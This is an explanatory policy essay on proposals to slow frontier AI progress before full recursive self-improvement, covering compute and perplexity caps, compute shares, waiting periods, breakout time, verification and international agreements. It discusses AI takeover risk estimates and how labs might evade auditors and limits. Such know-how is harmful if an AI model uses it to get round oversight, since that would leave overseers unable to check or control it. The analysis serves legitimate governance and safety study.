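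Freezing the frontier wouldn't immediately stop public models from improving by learning from closed ones. Closed models would stay on sale, so developers could keep distilling them until little was left to copy. If public models stalled because they had no stronger model to learn from, they would more likely stall near the level of the best *released* closed models than at their own present level. Developers couldn't distill models that companies kept to themselves. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026), Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models.

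The stall could come sooner if companies stopped selling their best models or got better at blocking distillation. It might not come at all if open-weight developers can discover methods for themselves.

If public models rise to the level at which the frontier is frozen, that level has to be below the automation threshold. Otherwise, within a year or so, everybody might have a model that could start the feedback loop.

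A limit must also be set below the threshold, because capped models will keep improving. If it has to hold for two years while they gain 7 points a year, it must start 14 points below, which is about a year of frontier progress at the recent average. With 1.5x algorithmic progress, a margin of 5 points would be enough, or four to five months of frontier progress. If the frontier is now moving twice as fast, it would cover these margins in half the time.

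Setting the limit is difficult when nobody knows where the threshold is. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. If so, a two-year limit under 3x progress would have to start immediately or be set below models that already exist.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives another reason to act early. In a podcast interview that Mowshowitz summarises in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he warns that a company that has built a very powerful system may not be able to hold it back safely, because leaks or theft could spread the system or the techniques behind it. A company that slows down before then has less that could leak or be stolen.

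### Caps on training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of superintelligence, has drafted an international agreement that would restrict research and ban training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations in training. Epoch AI estimates that several open-weight models have already been trained with more than that.

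Training Kimi K3 almost certainly took more than 10^24 FLOP. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so its training would pass 10^24 FLOP after about 1.6 trillion tokens, far less text than developers now use for large models.

New models trained under MIRI's cap would start out weaker than models people can already download. If K3's training run was ten times the size of the cap, capped models would score about 15 ECI points lower than K3 and would need about two years of progress at 3x a year to catch up. But anyone who wanted to start a loop could begin with K3 and improve it with post-training and better agent software, so restricting research and the use of chips would matter at least as much as the cap.

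Pachocki proposes shared limits on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Such a limit doesn't weaken as pretraining methods improve, because it restricts the result of training rather than the compute used. But it doesn't restrict post-training. If Ivanov's estimate applied to closed models, a perplexity cap would at most halve the speed of AI progress.

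Companies could also cheat by raising a model's perplexity without making it less capable. Larsen and colleagues note that a very capable model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite perplexity. An auditor would notice that, but might miss a subtler trick, such as a change in how the model splits text or an unusual training objective. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data and briefly retrain suspicious models to bring out hidden abilities. On balance they support the proposal, though they prefer other limits and would like this one to also cover research into better pretraining.

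### Slowing the research itself

The other main approach is to weaken the link from capable AI back to research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) sets out four options for American regulators. The group, which also wrote AI 2027, suggests starting with the simplest option and moving towards more effective but harder ones.

The simplest limit is a temporary pause, in which companies must use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. They could still stockpile training data for later, and their staff could find ways to run models more cheaply.

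Companies could resume training under a system of compute shares. They would have to use, for example, 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for making AI more capable. To stop them from getting round the limit, regulators would forbid them to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Auditors with access to the companies' systems would check that they follow these rules.

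Limiting the share of compute used for capabilities work would slow discovery as well as training. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety work would incidentally improve capabilities by as much as another 5% of compute would, for 10% in total. If a company had previously used all its compute for research, Tadepalli's formula implies that its software progress would slow to about 35% of its previous rate (0.1^0.45), before counting the loss of AI labour. A pace of 3x a year would fall to about 1.5x. Companies also use compute to serve customers, so their research compute would fall by less than 90%.

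Nearly all the code and results from the safety share would become public. The idea is that a company won't secretly use that share for capabilities work if its competitors would benefit too. But open-weight developers, including those outside the United States, would also benefit. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes starting the share at about 5% of compute and raising it only if the published work contains little that makes AI more capable.

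Regulators could instead restrict which models companies use for research. The group's best guess is that they should allow only models that finished training at least nine months ago. This rule would have little effect while progress is slow, but it would remove much of the help companies get from models when progress is fast. Companies would also normally release a model to the public before using it in their own research, the reverse of current practice.

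A nine-month rule would bring frontier companies close to the level of people who use public models. Public models are four to ten months behind the closed models already on sale, and perhaps another four months behind the companies' internal models. If an open-weight developer caught up a little, companies under the rule would be doing research with weaker models than anyone else could download.

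The AI Futures Project would most like to limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum. In the group's example, three companies would each average a risk of about 1% a month, and the chance of an irreversible AI takeover would be around 40%, compared with 75% at full speed. The group calls such a threshold enormously high and contrasts it with the one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour that American aviation rules allow.

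This option would let a company speed up if it could show that this was safe, and would reward it for choosing a safer but less efficient design. It would also require assessors to estimate the risk of something that has never happened, while companies press them for a low estimate. The simpler options give less precise control, but compliance with them is easier to check.

### Amodei's waiting period

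Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports a much shorter restriction. Reuters reports that he recommends companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes American legislation that includes such speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The other four elements are risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and pacing the frontier.

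Anthropic itself will wait 14 days. Amodei says the company may lengthen this period, and that even a short delay keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards.

A waiting period leaves researchers with the previous model, and the cost to them depends on how much worse it is. At 14 ECI points a year and 9% of research uplift per point, the waits compare as follows:

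| Minimum age of models used in research | Progress missed | Share of uplift left |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.5 points | 95% |
| 60 days | 2.3 points | 82% |
| 90 days | 3.5 points | 74% |
| 9 months | 10.5 points | 40% |

The loss would be greater if the frontier moved faster than 14 points a year, or if the latest points added more than the average. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reach a similar result with the AI Futures Project's latest model of an AI takeoff, in which a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. Both delays are longer than the waits, but far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

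In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait in Anthropic's rule almost laughably short. He optimistically allows for six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off, and six such waits would total 84 days. Anthropic calls its rule an experiment and a first step. A two-week wait could at least show whether such a rule is workable, but it would not prevent an acceleration.

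A delay before internal deployment needs a clear start and end. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that developers file a hash (a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights) with an auditor. For a fixed number of days, perhaps 10 at first and 90 later, they could use that version only for safety tests. They could still train it further, because banning this would encourage them to submit fewer versions for testing and let unused methods build up.

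### Breakout time

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. A limit on AI could work similarly. Governments would estimate how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the permitted models to dangerous ones, and set the limit so that inspectors had time to catch the team.

In a version from September 2026, the target is two to three years, though the true figure might be only one. Governments could reach it by reducing either the permitted capability or the number of chips anyone may hold. Companies might have to destroy the weights of their best models. If somebody leaked a better algorithm or released an open-weight model that was too capable, the limits would tighten to compensate.

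Breakout time fits the feedback loop better than a fixed cap because it accounts for AI speeding up the last stage of research. It also shows how much public models restrict what a limit can achieve. Even if closed models were destroyed, people could still start from the best model already downloaded.

If the frontier is one to two years from full recursive self-improvement at the current pace, and public models are six to eight months behind the frontier, a team with frontier resources could reach full recursive self-improvement from a public model in about one and a half to two and a half years. Destroying every closed model would therefore barely meet the target, and the rest of the margin would have to come from limits on chips and research.

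The table compares the designs by the part of the loop they act on.

| Design | What it slows or stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Building larger models with better algorithms | Research, smaller runs, post-training |
| Cap on perplexity | Building better base models | Research and post-training |
| Compute shares | Research and training together | Both, at a lower rate |
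| Minimum age for research models | The help that AI gives researchers | Training new models |
| Breakout-time limit | Capability and access to chips | Work with existing public models |

### Hidden training runs

A data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions, and satellites cannot measure how fast AI is improving itself. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (2026) contrasts this with successful arms control. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear explosions and covered only those in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect. The SALT agreements capped missiles, which satellites could count.

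Advocates of limits reply that outside evaluators should work inside the companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls these evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting such evaluators. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that the evaluators haven't received an employee's full access, because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

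*Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a Tech Trenches blog post about Anthropic's recent delay, complains that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day training starts. Anthropic also exempts alignment, safety and security work from its 14-day rule and decides for itself which work qualifies. The post accepts that Anthropic really did postpone something, because the company had already disclosed a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

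Inspectors can only enter buildings they know about. A secret cluster large enough for frontier training would need thousands of advanced chips, whose makers all depend on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Governments could therefore track new chips quite well. They know much less about where existing chips are, and they would have to look for ever smaller clusters as training came to need less compute.

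### Developers outside the agreement

Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first, but also because he believes AI has great benefits and companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz replies that the American lead is large enough to keep the risk from authoritarian states manageable. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters.

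The AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. ChinaTalk expects that limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Halving the compute used in a training run lowers the model's score by only about 4.5 ECI points, or roughly four months of progress at the recent average rate.

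Delaying model releases might not shrink the lead. If American companies held back each model for six more months, Chinese developers would also have to wait six months longer to learn from it. Public models, most of which come from those developers, would be delayed too.

These replies address who stays ahead, but not whether anyone starts the loop. A developer outside the agreement could be well behind at first and still pass the threshold a few years later. Slowing the leaders delays this while the developer depends on them. After that, only chip shortages or its own decision would hold it back.

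The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models such a race between two players. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to expect more harm from a catastrophe, not when it gets fewer chips. The game is abstract, but the result suggests that sharing evidence of danger with Beijing could do more than export controls.

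The AI Futures Project proposes an international plan in which the United States and China agree to pause frontier research for a couple of years, with elaborate checks against cheating. Semafor's *View* (2026) compares the plan to a fairy tale because it needs so much cooperation between leaders. The two governments have so far set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

### Research that nobody can police

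An agreement can forbid a large training run, but a researcher can have an idea anywhere and test a simple version on a few chips. Regulators also can't easily separate dangerous research from useful research. The AI Futures Project expects most work to mix safety and capabilities, and thinks companies will always understand the difference better than their regulator.

Christiano nevertheless wants to pause algorithmic progress at the frontier until security and alignment are ready. This is more practical than it sounds if he means the few companies with the most chips and experienced staff, because inspectors could check their compute budgets without judging every idea. Small experiments elsewhere would continue but would mostly find small gains.

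That reply is weaker for post-training, where public models can already do useful work in ten hours on a single chip. A group with a downloaded model can improve it without a training run that others would notice, and can publish the method for others to use. A limit can slow this by restricting the supply of better models to learn from, but no realistic inspection system would find every such experiment.

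### Progress that builds up behind a limit

If companies keep finding better algorithms that they aren't allowed to use, the unused progress builds up. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. A company that broke the limit, or waited until it ended, could use all of those algorithms at once.

If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, it would be nine times as high after two years. If the stock of AI chips also kept growing by 3.3x a year, a company could make its first unrestricted training run almost eleven times as large. Together, these gains would add about 30 ECI points, slightly more than the 28 points the frontier would have gained in two years at 14 points a year. The limit would then have only delayed the progress, and two years of it would arrive in one release.

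Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the later rush does more damage than the extra time prevents. Governments could also lift the limit gradually to prevent the rush. Every other way of slowing AI has a similar problem, since companies can move chips back to research or start using the models they held back.

Theft could matter more for public models than a gradual build-up. If someone stole and published the weights of a frozen frontier model, the 8-point gap would close in a day, and inspectors would have no training run to find. Amodei says Anthropic used part of its delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.
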